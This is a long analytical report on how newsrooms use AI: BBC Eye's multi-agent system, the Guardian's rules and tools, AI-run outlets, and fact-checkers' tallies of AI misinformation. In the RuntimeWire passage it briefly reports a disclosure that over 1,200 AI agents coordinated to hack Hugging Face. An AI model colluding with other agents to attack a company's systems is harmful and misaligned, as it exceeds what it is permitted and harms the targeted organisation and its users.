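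The Guardian's investigation traced changes in language over the century, including subtle shifts in how MPs framed immigration. A preprint, *A Century of Immigration Rhetoric in the UK Parliament*, covers the same debates, though its abstract doesn't mention the Guardian. The preprint found that Labour has spoken more positively about immigration than the Conservatives since the early 1960s and that the gap widened in the early 1980s. All the major parties have become more negative in the past 15 years, and Conservative and Reform UK MPs now discuss immigration in the most negative terms since 1923.

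Similar methods have produced different results elsewhere. *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, by Card, Chang and colleagues, classified 200,000 speeches in Congress and found that American politicians talk about immigration much more positively on average than they once did, although the framing has become more polarised. In *Framing Migration* (2025), Ghafouri and six co-authors used LLMs to study the British debates. They found that over time MPs referred less to national immigration law and more to international law and human rights, a change that counting positive and negative speeches would not detect.

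Moran said the Guardian's project "couldn't have been done without AI". This is true of a detailed comparison by party and year, but less true of the broad trend. Researchers could draw 100 speeches at random from each year and label all 10,000 by hand. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for a single year but only 3 for a decade, which is small enough to detect a large change. Splitting the sample by party would widen the margins, so using AI to read every speech is most useful for that comparison.

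### The Colonist Report on flood relief in Nigeria

The Colonist Report had far fewer resources than Reuters or the Guardian. Kevin-Alerechi, who founded it in 2023, works with freelancers and also has two part-time jobs, according to Research to Action's *AI at work in one small Nigerian newsroom* (2025). After floods in Rivers State, southern Nigeria, in October 2024, the newsroom used ChatGPT and Gemini to go through 3,000 pages of government documents. Its story showed that flooded communities had received too little support. It turned the published story into an automated podcast with NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies.

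Reading 3,000 pages at two minutes each would take a person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. A large newspaper could spare a reporter for that long, but someone with two other jobs probably could not find the time. So the story was possible without AI, though perhaps not for this newsroom. Kevin-Alerechi told the conference that AI lets small outlets like hers do more despite their limited resources.

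It also matters that she used chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, concludes that customised tools provide more value than off-the-shelf ones because each investigation is different. That may be true for newsrooms that can afford a developer, but without chatbots, those that can't would realistically have to read fewer documents.

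But a general chatbot is particularly risky for a story like this one, which is largely about something missing. Three thousand pages probably amount to more than a million words, more than most chatbots could take in at once at the time, so a reporter would usually have to upload them in batches. If a chatbot reports a payment that the government never made, a reporter can discover the mistake by looking for the page. But if it overlooks a real payment, the reporter has no page to look up, and the newsroom could wrongly report that a community got nothing. The best protection is to search the documents again in another way, such as by village name, and to ask the officials and the residents. Kevin-Alerechi advised that journalists "should not give it 100% trust".

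### BBC Eye and ten thousand Russian posts

BBC Eye's system, Haystack, did more of the work itself than the others. Four people who worked on the project describe it in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, published on 12 June 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Christopher Giles* page. The team was investigating Russkaya Obshina, currently the largest nationalist group in Russia, which works with the authorities to campaign against migrants. Reporters had already interviewed more than a dozen people and seen financial documents, but they wanted to know how large the wider movement was.

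They began with a list of more than ten nationalist groups. Haystack then worked in stages:

- A supervisor agent took the reporter's instruction and passed it to the agent for that task.
- A collection agent downloaded posts from Russian social media, about 10,000 in all.
- An assessment agent examined the text and images of the posts for signals such as nationalist ideology, references to migrants, raids and violence against minorities. It made 55,000 assessments, or five or six per post.
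- An analysis agent turned a reporter's question, such as how many posts refer to raids on migrant workers, into a database query and summarised the result.

At first, the supervisor agent did not always follow the reporter's directions. The developers fixed this by giving it examples of correct behaviour and having it ask for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. They also explored a version that would collect, assess and analyse posts from a single complex prompt, but decided against it because the models were less likely to guess when a reporter gave instructions at every stage.

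Changing the wording of the labels also helped. Reporters initially asked the system to label a post as definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not containing a raid. They got more precise leads after cutting the options to "yes", "no" and "not sure". A plausible reason is that nobody had defined the boundary between "probably" and "definitely", so the model had to set it anew for each post.

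The team reviewed the model's assessments and reasoning, and checked its hundreds of leads by hand. Haystack also found coded terms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist", which Russian experts on the team verified. The main finding was that Russkaya Obshina appeared to be the most active of all the groups on the ground, with patrols and raids on workplaces, shops, nightclubs and hostels.

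The posts alone are weaker evidence for that finding than the number of assessments might suggest, because they record what groups say they do. A group that films every raid will look more active than one that doesn't post about its raids, and ten posts about one raid can look like ten raids. Reporters also chose how many posts to assess. The team's interviews and documents strengthen the evidence, and its members are careful to describe the result as the extent to which the groups *talked* about their activities. However, they don't give an error rate for the 55,000 assessments, so readers can't tell how far to trust the counts.

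The team estimates that the same work would have taken weeks or months by hand, which seems about right. One person spending a minute on each post would need about 170 hours, and longer if they had to judge five or six things about each one. Reuters used AI for a similar job in its series on Donald Trump's campaign of retribution, for which reporters built databases of thousands of media posts.

### Code written by AI

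Haystack's analysis agent writes database queries for reporters who may not be able to read them. The conference panel discussed the same practice as "vibe-coding", which means describing in ordinary language what a program should do and letting an LLM write it. McNeill was wary of it and said reporters have to be able to justify every coding decision, because someone who doesn't know what the code is doing will not catch its errors. Sondre Ulvund Solstad, a senior data journalist at The Economist, agreed that journalists should not use such code without inspecting or understanding it. But he welcomed the way AI lets many more people write programs, and he encouraged them to be open about how they had worked.

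McNeill and BBC Eye largely agree in principle but differ in emphasis, and the difference matters most for a reporter with no training in programming. Under McNeill's standard, such a reporter could not publish a figure from an AI-written program unless a colleague who can read the code had reviewed it. BBC Eye counts it as a benefit that reporters without data training can now get answers from a database. Moran was closer to McNeill's view in the closing session, where he warned journalists against using Claude and similar models for tasks they have no expertise in.

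An invented example illustrates McNeill's concern. A state publishes flood payments for 100 villages. The average is 50,000 naira in 60 of them, and the other 40 entries are blank because nobody filed a return. A program that skips the blanks gives an average of 50,000, while one that treats them as zeros gives 30,000. Both run without an error message, and an LLM may write either one without mentioning how it handles the blanks, though the difference could decide the headline.

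A reporter can catch such errors without reading the code by running the program on ten villages and checking the results by hand, or by having a second model write the program independently and comparing the results. Both are worth doing, but checking ten villages with complete returns would not expose the problem with the blanks, and two models may make the same assumption. Better models will make fewer programming mistakes, but someone will still have to decide what a blank means, because that depends on how officials filled in the form.

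McNeill's rule therefore seems right for any number that a newsroom publishes. It is stricter than necessary for finding leads, provided that reporters then verify each lead against the original document or post. Journalists are already trying out the practice. The Reuters Institute's recent articles include one by a journalist who used AI to rebuild two data projects in days instead of weeks, and another on what its author learned from vibe-coding a dashboard.

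### Checking machine output by sample

Checking all 55,000 labels by hand would take up most of the time that the software saved, so the usual solution is to check a random sample. If a reporter compares 300 randomly chosen labels with the original posts and finds no errors, the reporter can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 labels being right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and at higher error rates it would be even lower.

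Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer, but it works only when the sample contains no errors. With three errors in 300, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

An error rate of 1% would still mean about 550 wrong labels out of 55,000. That may not matter if they are scattered evenly, but it can matter a great deal when the thing a reporter is looking for is rare. In the following invented example, 200 of 10,000 posts describe a raid:

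| | Labelled "raid" | Labelled "no raid" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a raid | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Does not | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 0.8%, but the software has missed 40% of the posts about raids. Checking every post labelled "raid" would not reveal the missed posts, because all 120 of those labels are correct. BBC Eye's manual review of its leads was this type of check. It protects against false accusations, which matters most, but can't show how much the system missed.

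To find out how many posts about raids the software missed, a reporter has to look at the posts labelled "no raid". Even if a sample of 300 from that group contained no missed posts, the whole group could still contain nearly 100, almost as many as the software found. A better test is to list raids known from other sources, such as court records or local news, and check how many of the posts about them the software picked out.

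The calculation also depends on the sample being random. Errors may cluster in one group's slang or in photographs with writing on them, and the first 300 posts in the database might contain neither. The checker also has to be right, which for Russian posts means reading the Russian, since a mistranslation could mislead the checker in the same way as the model. The result applies only to the version of the system that produced those labels. BBC Eye's team changed its prompts repeatedly as it checked the output, which is a sensible way to improve a system, but an error rate for the final version would require a fresh sample.

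Sampling is enough for totals and trends, but not for a claim about a particular person, because even with a low average error rate, a newsroom can wrongly accuse someone. A newsroom that names a colonel based on 73 mentions can and should read them all.

### Records that no search can return

Checking a sample of labels also doesn't account for documents that never reached the software. In Damascus, Dalatey found thousands of shredded papers outside the office of the head of the General Intelligence Directorate, and archives that had burned to ash. A television crew left files in a courtyard, where rain soaked them, and a local journalist working with a foreign newspaper stole several hard drives. Many of the surviving reports on dead prisoners identify them only by a five-digit number, so relatives couldn't find those reports by name even in a perfect index.

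Kevin-Alerechi made a related point about rural Nigeria, where reliable government data often do not exist or are hard to get. "AI cannot give you data that is not already available," she said. If nobody has counted the flooded houses in a village, an LLM has no count to retrieve. It can estimate one from other villages or make up a plausible number, and a hurried reporter could mistake either for a fact. Kevin-Alerechi believes AI cannot take journalists' jobs because they can go to the village and ask people there.

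Some records are also false. A gravedigger testified in court that the logbooks of the Syrian burials undercounted the dead. According to two of Reuters's witnesses, the written orders for moving the bodies to Dhumair described the job as transporting dirt and sand to a construction site. Even an accurate software translation of those orders would not have revealed the grave. Reporters learned what was in the trucks from the men who drove and repaired them.

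## Newsroom rules, training and human oversight

The Guardian's work on generative AI used to focus on building products. Chris Moran, its head of editorial innovation, told the 2026 conference that this changed about a year earlier, when he realised that the most consequential AI tools were the chatbots any journalist could open in a browser. An editor can cancel an experimental product but has little control over what a reporter pastes into ChatGPT. The Guardian now requires all staff to take AI training and puts more of its effort into internal tools.

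Much of the evidence on newsroom rules comes from editors and managers like Moran describing their own organisations. They know the rules, and the reasons for them, better than outsiders do. But they may not know how often reporters break the rules, and those who do know have little incentive to publicise it. Their accounts therefore can't show whether rules or training reduce the number of mistakes that reach readers.

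### The Guardian's training and editorial code

The training covers how language models work, how often they rely on low-quality sources, and why reporters should be sceptical of anything the models produce. Moran said it was not about "10 prompting techniques that will change your life". AI training of any kind was still uncommon among the British journalists in the 2024 survey.

The Guardian also rewrote its rules. Its earlier policy barred journalists from using generative AI to make text or images for direct publication except in exceptional circumstances, as Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi explain in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*. Since March 2026 journalists have been able to use it for a limited set of jobs, such as suggesting image descriptions for blind readers, analysing parliamentary documents and transcribing audio. Guardian News & Media's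 *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) requires explicit approval from a senior duty editor for any significant use. In Britain, that means one of about five people at the top of the newsroom. The Guardian must also tell readers about such use, which it does in a footnote, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.

The code does not define "significant". If the word covered every transcript, those few editors would have little time for other work. A definition limited to text written by a model would let a reporter base a story on an AI summary of 3,000 pages without asking anyone. The code refers journalists to separate AI principles and transparency guidelines, but each case still requires judgement, and the reporter who wants to use the tool is the first to make it.

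The Guardian relaxed its rules without becoming more optimistic about the technology. Its March 2026 code describes generative AI as "not reliable or consistent", the same words that MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* quotes from an earlier version. According to Moran, the paper revised the code because AI is now widely available to journalists and audiences. That seems sensible, because editors would know less about how their staff use AI under a ban that many people ignore than under a rule that lets staff ask permission.

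The code has more force than a statement of principles because compliance is a term of employment, freelancers must also follow it, and readers can complain to the readers' editor and then appeal to a review panel. But readers can only complain about what they notice. Someone who is misquoted may complain about an invented quotation, but a reporter who skipped the approval step without making a mistake will probably never face a complaint.

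### Topic pages and easy-read articles

The Guardian's internal tools include a chatbot that helps journalists search the paper's archive and a program that summarises speeches and compares MPs' positions. Both can make mistakes, but the journalists who use them can check the original article or speech before publishing.

On the day of the conference, the Guardian also launched Storylines, an AI feature for readers. It appears on tag pages, which collect all the paper's articles on one topic. Moran explains in Briefly's *Why The Guardian's first reader-facing AI product isn't a chatbot* that a model goes through the 200 most recent articles under a tag and picks out three storylines as the main ones. It then writes a very short title for each.

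Before the launch, Moran's team asked editors to examine at least ten of these pages over two weeks, and the data scientists used their detailed feedback to improve the model. Digiday reported that the feature was still being tested on only ten tag pages. The Guardian has about 27,000, and Moran said it would never use Storylines on all of them and would avoid some kinds of page altogether. The Guardian can also switch the feature off. A misleading title could still do some harm, for instance by presenting an allegation as a fact, but journalists and editors produce the articles underneath.

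Moran is also positive about easy-read versions, which present an article in short sentences and plain words for people who find standard text difficult. He argues that a model does better when it converts well-structured material into a format with clear rules. An editor can also compare the result with the original line by line, which is much easier than checking an answer a model has put together from hundreds of articles.

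### Whether a newspaper should have its own chatbot

The Guardian has no chatbot for readers, and Moran said there would be "a very high bar" for building one. He doubts it would be accurate or reflect the paper's values and voice, and thinks its quality would be hard to measure. He also doubts its answers would count as Guardian journalism, even if they came entirely from the archive, because nobody at the paper would have commissioned or edited them.

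His most interesting point is about accountability. A newspaper article is a fixed text, so an editor can approve it before publication, and everyone who reads it after a correction sees the same correction. A chatbot writes a new answer each time. Suppose a newspaper's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 98% of them right. It gives 200 wrong answers, most of which are each seen by only one reader, and there is no article where the paper can post a correction. The paper could log the answers and write to the people affected, but only after finding out which 200 were wrong.

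The Guardian's position is somewhat awkward because chatbots already use its journalism to answer questions. In February 2025 its parent company agreed to let ChatGPT show users extended summaries of Guardian reporting, with attribution and links (OpenAI, 2025). Moran objects to machine-written answers that appear as the Guardian's own work, while ChatGPT's answers appear under OpenAI's name, which is a real difference in responsibility. But a reader who gets a garbled summary with a Guardian link beneath it may still blame the Guardian.

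Moran contrasted the Guardian with the Financial Times and the Washington Post, which have both built chatbots for readers. One argument for building one is that readers already ask chatbots about the news, and a publisher that runs its own can at least choose the sources and see the questions. Florent Daudens, who runs an AI company that serves publishers, told a conference in Copenhagen that newsrooms could use those questions to find subjects that need more reporting. At the same event, Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard, said AI can answer very specific questions but warned that it could also stop publishers from learning what their audiences need. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) covers both talks and mentions that Aftonbladet and Expressen, rival Swedish tabloids, built chatbots about the football World Cup.

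A chatbot that covers one subject is easier to get right than one that covers everything. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs Chat Migrante, which draws only on selected official sources and Factchequeado's own journalism. Its contract with the developer includes regular automated testing, and its staff run their own evaluation every two weeks. This partly answers Moran's concern about measuring quality, because testers can list common questions, agree on the right answers and repeat the test whenever the software changes. A general newspaper could do the same, but no list would cover everything its readers might ask. The Financial Times and the Washington Post have therefore taken on a harder task than Factchequeado, although a wrong answer about immigration rules could hurt a user much more than a wrong answer about a film.

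### Why editors doubt the human check

The Institute's broadest account of newsroom rules is an August 2026 study by Ramaa Sharma, a former BBC news executive. For the Reuters Institute, Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries and found three broad approaches to governing AI:

- Some newsrooms have no formal policy, often because they lack the time or money to write one, and their journalists simply use tools like ChatGPT.
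- Others have written guidelines, a committee drawn from several departments, and a person who reviews what the AI produces.
- Some larger organisations, including the BBC, Finland's YLE and Czech Television, employ people whose main job is responsible AI.

People in almost every newsroom still regarded human review as the main protection against AI's errors, but many doubted that it could handle the workload. Annika Ruoranen, formerly in charge of responsible AI at YLE, said governing AI falls to middle managers who are already fully occupied with daily stories. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said editors now go through AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", including copy they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing, and that this is tiring them out.

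Fatigue matters because review gets worse as volume rises. To take invented figures, suppose one AI draft in ten contains an error. An editor who reviews 20 drafts a day and catches 90% of the errors will miss one every five days. If the same editor reviews 100 drafts a day and tiredness lowers the catch rate to 70%, three errors will get through every day. That is 15 times as many errors from five times as many drafts. A newsroom can therefore follow its human-review rule fully and still publish many more mistakes.

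Thorough review also uses up the time that AI was supposed to save, which Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call a "verification tax". Rewriting a local story in the BBC's house style takes about 30 minutes. An AI tool called Style Assist is meant to shorten that considerably, but a journalist must approve every story before publication. If this check took ten minutes, the BBC would save up to 20 minutes a story, and the easiest way to save more would be to check less carefully.

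Reuters faces the same problem at much higher speed. It can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds, but it requires journalists to verify anything AI-generated first. In that time a person can do little more than compare one number with a press release. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out that traders quickly notice a wrong number, whereas an error in political or investigative reporting can go unnoticed for months. Their comparison relies on documents the three organisations had published, so it is better evidence of official policy than of daily practice.

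Reviewers may also trust AI too much. Sharma cites a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, on what they call cognitive surrender, the tendency to defer to a machine whose answers sound fluent and confident. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people accepted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. Editors may do better than the participants, since finding mistakes is their job. But Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Media Trust in Nigeria, sees something similar among young journalists, who he said "are not thinking a lot" because they want to finish quickly.

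European law gives publishers another reason to keep human review, though not necessarily to do it well. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, an intellectual property lawyer who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, is sceptical about how the exemption will work because journalists can very easily skip opening the sources an AI system cites. Readers can't tell how thoroughly an unlabelled article was reviewed.

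### Controls built into the systems

Sharma concludes that newsrooms should design systems that do not depend on people catching every error. Scroll has taken the most direct step by limiting how much AI-assisted material its staff have to review. In the invented example above, cutting the load from 100 drafts to 20 would prevent nearly all the errors that got through, even with the same software, but the newsroom would lose most of the extra output.

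Raghu is also working on a more ambitious idea, the News Atom, which she developed as a fellow at the Institute. It labels each sentence of a story with where the information came from, who said it and in what context. For example, if an article reports that a driver had been drinking, according to the police, a summary may drop "according to the police" and present an accusation as fact. If the original sentence were labelled as a police claim, a program could at least detect the missing attribution. Raghu and the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, are exploring whether the idea could become a shared standard. The sentences would first have to be labelled correctly, and if an AI system did the labelling, its work would also need checking.

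Another approach is to look for patterns across thousands of outputs, which can reveal bias that even a careful editor reading one story at a time could not see. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's responsible AI team, gave the example of a translation system that prefers male pronouns. Such a system might write "he" 60% of the time when the original texts don't reveal people's sex and the figure should be 50%. Three translations in a row with "he" would be poor evidence of a problem, because a fair system would produce them 13% of the time and the biased one 22%. In 10,000 translations, however, the biased system would write "he" about 6,000 times, while a fair one would almost always write it between 4,800 and 5,200 times.

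Newsrooms have started to examine their own journalism. Aftonbladet experimented with measuring who appears in its coverage. Its former AI director, Martin Schori, said women read little of its politics coverage, probably because of how the paper covers politics and not because they dislike the subject.

Publishers have much less control over other companies' software. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at Der Spiegel, complained to Sharma that outside AI systems take the magazine's journalism apart, put it back together and attach the magazine's name to the result. Der Spiegel is working with companies including Google on how their products present its articles. The Guardian and the BBC helped found SPUR, a coalition of more than 30 media organisations that wants common standards for dealing with AI platforms. These efforts depend on the technology companies' cooperation, whereas Scroll could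 limit its editors' workload on its own.

### Newsrooms run by AI agents

A few new outlets have handed most of the editorial process to AI agents. For *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, which the Institute first published in October, Kahn (2026) interviewed five people behind such outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. The outlets differ mainly in where in the process a person steps in.

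Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, involves people least. Its software goes through five steps:

1. Two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, independently gather news each morning.
2. Automated checks filter what they find.
3. The system chooses stories and writes them according to a public charter.
4. Separate AI verifiers check the articles and block any in which they detect a problem.
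5. An AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

Emilio Salmeri, the software developer who publishes the site, sets the rules and deals with problems after publication, but does not select or read stories before they appear. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*. The charter also bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and any details that could identify a child. These bans reduce the harm an error can do, but the ban on court reporting also excludes a good deal of news.

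Redazione Zero has published four corrections, including one about a fact-check that the system had misinterpreted. Four corrections could mean that the site made very few mistakes or that readers noticed very few of them, so the count is not an error rate. The verifiers should have caught this misinterpretation, but a second model can make the same mistake as the first.

RuntimeWire, an American technology site that Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, is better known because it beat Wired by three hours on a major story. At a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its AI agents had communicated with one another to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody there, but Merket spotted the disclosure in a live transcript and gave it to the system, which checked it against the speakers' details, official material and records of earlier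 incidents. The first version went online about six minutes later.

The story shows how fast agents can work, but a person made the most important decisions. Merket noticed the disclosure and judged that it was newsworthy and well enough supported to publish. The story was also unusually suitable for software because the company had made the admission in public and a transcript already existed. The agents would have been much less useful if someone had needed to persuade an OpenAI employee to talk.

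Merket puts his own name on every article because he is responsible for it. Guardian readers are entitled to expect that the journalist named on an article wrote it. Both practices give readers someone to complain to, but only the Guardian's byline identifies who wrote the article. RuntimeWire does label its AI-generated work, as do the other outlets Kahn examined.

The other three concentrate on local news. Moj Kraj, in Croatia, monitors more than 2,000 sources covering over 124 localities and produces roughly 100 drafts a day. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on neutrality and other qualities, and only 20 to 30 pass. That is about one story per locality every four to six days, which may still be more than some villages had before. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items collected from other sites' feeds, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits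 and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings. He says these drafts are about 90% ready. The site does not yet make a profit. At Journal Métro in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud is the only human employee and verifies every draft before publication.

Robichaud's arrangement is the closest to ordinary human review, but it depends on one person with no colleague to share the work. De Leon's seems more sustainable because it saves his attention for the stories where a mistake would matter most. Neither arrangement is proof of accuracy, and Abu-Fadel notes that the article did not independently audit any of the outlets and that all of them are small.

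Established publishers are trying agents more cautiously. The Norwegian newspaper VG has an app, VG X, that AI manages almost entirely. The AI groups VG's articles and videos into stories and updates the summaries around the clock, and editors can type requests for changes in the app. The summaries can be wrong, but unlike Redazione Zero, VG X starts from reporting by VG's own journalists.

### A database of AI projects

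The Institute's interviews and case studies cover a few dozen organisations. For a wider view, it has turned to the J·Index, a free database of AI use in the news media built by Katya Gorchinskaya, a Ukrainian consultant and former journalist. By September 2026 it held 3,326 cases going back to 2012 (Langer, 2026, *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed*). It covers 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*.

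Gorchinskaya finds some of the database's cases through her own research. She also directs an AI agent, Claude Code, to search for cases in areas where the database seems to have few, such as a particular region or type of tool. Since June 2026, an automated program has also checked about 20 trade and industry sources for new cases. She says she reviews every search by hand before adding anything. Each case gets a row with 20 fields, including the organisation, the tool, the funder and a link to the source.

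A case is included if even one journalist has taken up one tool. Gorchinskaya places each case on a five-stage scale, from access to a tool to full reorganisation around AI. Only 35 cases, about 1%, come from organisations at the final stage. About one in ten cases involves advertising, subscriptions or another commercial activity. Langer concludes that editors who fear everyone else is ahead of them are probably wrong.

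That is plausible, but the database can't establish it, because 1% of cases does not mean 1% of newsrooms. One large publisher may account for 20 small projects, which makes reorganised companies look rarer than they are. But a company that rebuilds itself around AI is more likely to announce it than a reporter who starts using transcription software, which makes reorganised companies look more common. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

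The growth of the database is just as hard to interpret. It grew 56%, from 2,127 cases at its launch at the end of June to 3,326 in early September, because Gorchinskaya and her software found more cases, many of them presumably years old, not because newsrooms adopted that much more AI in ten weeks. The J·Index is most useful to an editor who wants to know whether anyone has tried something and whom to call about it.

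Gorchinskaya told the Institute that leadership and a public service mindset are key to putting AI into practice. They may well be, but some failed projects may also have had good leaders.

### Unions and AI

Journalists' unions have so far objected most strongly when they think managers are using AI to replace staff. In December 2024, nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike over the proposed sale of the Observer, its Sunday sister paper. The National Union of Journalists accused managers of using ChatGPT and Claude during the strike to suggest headlines and write image descriptions, and called this an attempt to undermine collective bargaining. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report that the Guardian's management disputes details of that account.

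The Guardian now explicitly allows the use of AI to write image descriptions. The union's objection did not depend on how well AI does the task, because a strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping work, and software that keeps part of that work going weakens the pressure. The Guardian's code says AI may enhance its journalists' expertise "but not replace it", which sets a standard for how journalists work but does not guarantee how many of them the paper will employ. A union that wants such a guarantee would need to get it into an agreement with the employer.

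In the United States, unions at the New York Times, ProPublica and the newspaper chain McClatchy have also made formal complaints or raised formal concerns about AI, according to Aspen Digital. In France, the national journalists' union condemned 400 job cuts at the newspaper group EBRA in October 2026 and warned that they would deepen readers' distrust. The union says the cuts are being made in favour of AI, according to a franceinfo headline listed in *Inside the Rise of “AI-Native” Newsrooms Run by Autonomous Agents* (White, 2026). Newspapers were cutting staff long before chatbots existed, so some of those jobs might have gone anyway, but the cuts would still leave fewer journalists to check what the software writes.

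## How much of the misinformation that fact-checkers see is made with AI

Aos Fatos checked 619 claims in 2025, and 16% of them involved AI-generated content, up from 7% the year before. Fabricated pictures and videos accounted for much of the growth. Its founder, Tai Nalon, gave these figures at the 2026 conference. Fact-checkers elsewhere report shares of roughly 15% to 25%. These shares describe the claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, so they don't directly measure how much of the misinformation the public sees is made with AI.

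Sixteen percent of 619 is about 99 claims, or roughly two a week. The Reuters Institute article gives no total for 2024, so it is hard to judge how much the number of AI claims grew. If Aos Fatos also checked 619 claims that year, about 43 involved AI, and the number more than doubled. If it checked 1,200, about 84 did, and the number rose by less than a fifth. The article also doesn't define AI-generated content, so it is unclear whether the count includes, for example, a real video with a cloned voice added.

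Nalon also said that AI-generated content had received more than 32 million views on TikTok in Brazil, and that AI-related disinformation had drawn 2.1 million interactions, such as likes and shares, on Facebook and Instagram. Brazil has about 213 million people, so 32 million views is about one for every seven people, though heavy TikTok users probably account for many of the views. Some viewers will have recognised the fakes, or liked them as jokes. Whether 32 million is a lot depends on how many views false claims made without AI, or ordinary news, received on TikTok over the same period.

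### From checked claims to claims in circulation

Fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading, harmful and checkable. If claims made with AI are more likely than other false claims to have these qualities, the tally will overstate AI's share of misinformation.

Suppose that a false claim made with AI is twice as likely to be chosen as any other. This factor of two is an assumption, not a measurement. The calculation then goes as follows:

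1. A share of 16% means 16 AI claims for every 84 others.
2. Fact-checkers picked the AI claims at double the rate, so halving the 16 puts both groups on the same footing. That leaves 8 AI claims for every 84 others.
3. Eight out of 92 is 8.7%, so about 9% of the claims available to check were made with AI.

In general, if *s* is the share among checked claims and AI claims are *k* times as likely to be chosen, the share among available claims is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). The answer depends heavily on *k*:

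| Chance that an AI claim is chosen, relative to others | AI share of available claims if 16% of checks involve AI |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 28% |
| Equally likely | 16% |
| Twice as likely | 9% |
| Four times as likely | 5% |

There is reason to expect fact-checkers' tallies to overstate AI's share of misinformation. Clara Jiménez Cruz told the conference that Maldita often has to respond to obvious AI fakes because they have gone viral. But the tallies could also understate AI's share, because a fact-checker with little time may skip a fake that hardly anyone would believe. AI-written text also carries few signs of its origin, so a false article written by a chatbot would probably be counted as an ordinary falsehood.

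The rise from 7% to 16% is more reliable than either figure alone. If fact-checkers were twice as likely to choose an AI claim as any other claim in both years, AI's share of the available claims rose from 3.6% to 8.7%, which is about the same proportional growth. For selection to explain the entire rise, fact-checkers' preference for AI claims over others would have had to become about two and a half times as strong in a single year. That seems too large a change, although some of the rise may well reflect greater attention to AI.

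### Counts from Brazil and India

A second Brazilian fact-checker, Lupa, found a steeper rise. According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), Lupa recorded 39 AI cases in 2024, or 4.6% of its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25%. These percentages imply about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025. The number of AI cases quadrupled, but their share grew more than fivefold because Lupa checked about 40% fewer other claims. AI fakes may have taken up its staff's time, or it may have had fewer staff.

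Aos Fatos had a higher AI share than Lupa in 2024 but a lower one in 2025. Both organisations presumably monitor much the same Brazilian social media, so most of the gap between 16% and 25% probably comes from differences in what they chose to check and how they classified it. That is a good reason not to treat either number as the rate in Brazil.

Lupa also found a change in what people used AI for. In 2024 they used it mainly for scams, such as fake videos of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites. In 2025 almost 45% of the AI content had an ideological slant, up from 33% the year before. The number of political fakes rose from about 13 to about 70. The remaining cases also more than tripled, so the political fakes did not replace the scams.

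At the Indian fact-checker BOOM, the share of checks related to AI doubled to 20% in 2025. Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, counted 39 AI-generated videos or images that year in its *Year in Review*, but without a total, the count is little help in judging how common such content is.

### The European count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, publishes the most useful tally because it is monthly and draws on dozens of organisations. EDMO sends a questionnaire to its 55 member fact-checkers, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory committee. Between 34 and 38 of them contributed to each of the December, March and September counts below.

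For the last three months of 2025, EDMO (2026), EDMO (2025) and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) each reported a new record for the share of fact-checked misinformation made with AI. The share reached 20% in January 2026 and again in March, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). It has since fallen, as EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) shows.

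| Month | Fact-checking articles | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

Between October and January the share rose by about 2.7 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have passed 40% by September, but September's share was slightly lower than December's. News events explain some of the movement. In March, 39% of all the articles concerned the war on Iran, and people on both sides of the war made AI scenes of combat. Fakes may also have improved so that fact-checkers now miss more of them, in which case the true share may still be rising.

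Small changes in the table mean little. November had five fewer AI cases than October, but the total number of cases fell proportionally more, so the AI share rose to a record. The organisations that reply also vary from month to month, and one that specialises in pictures will raise the average whenever it replies.

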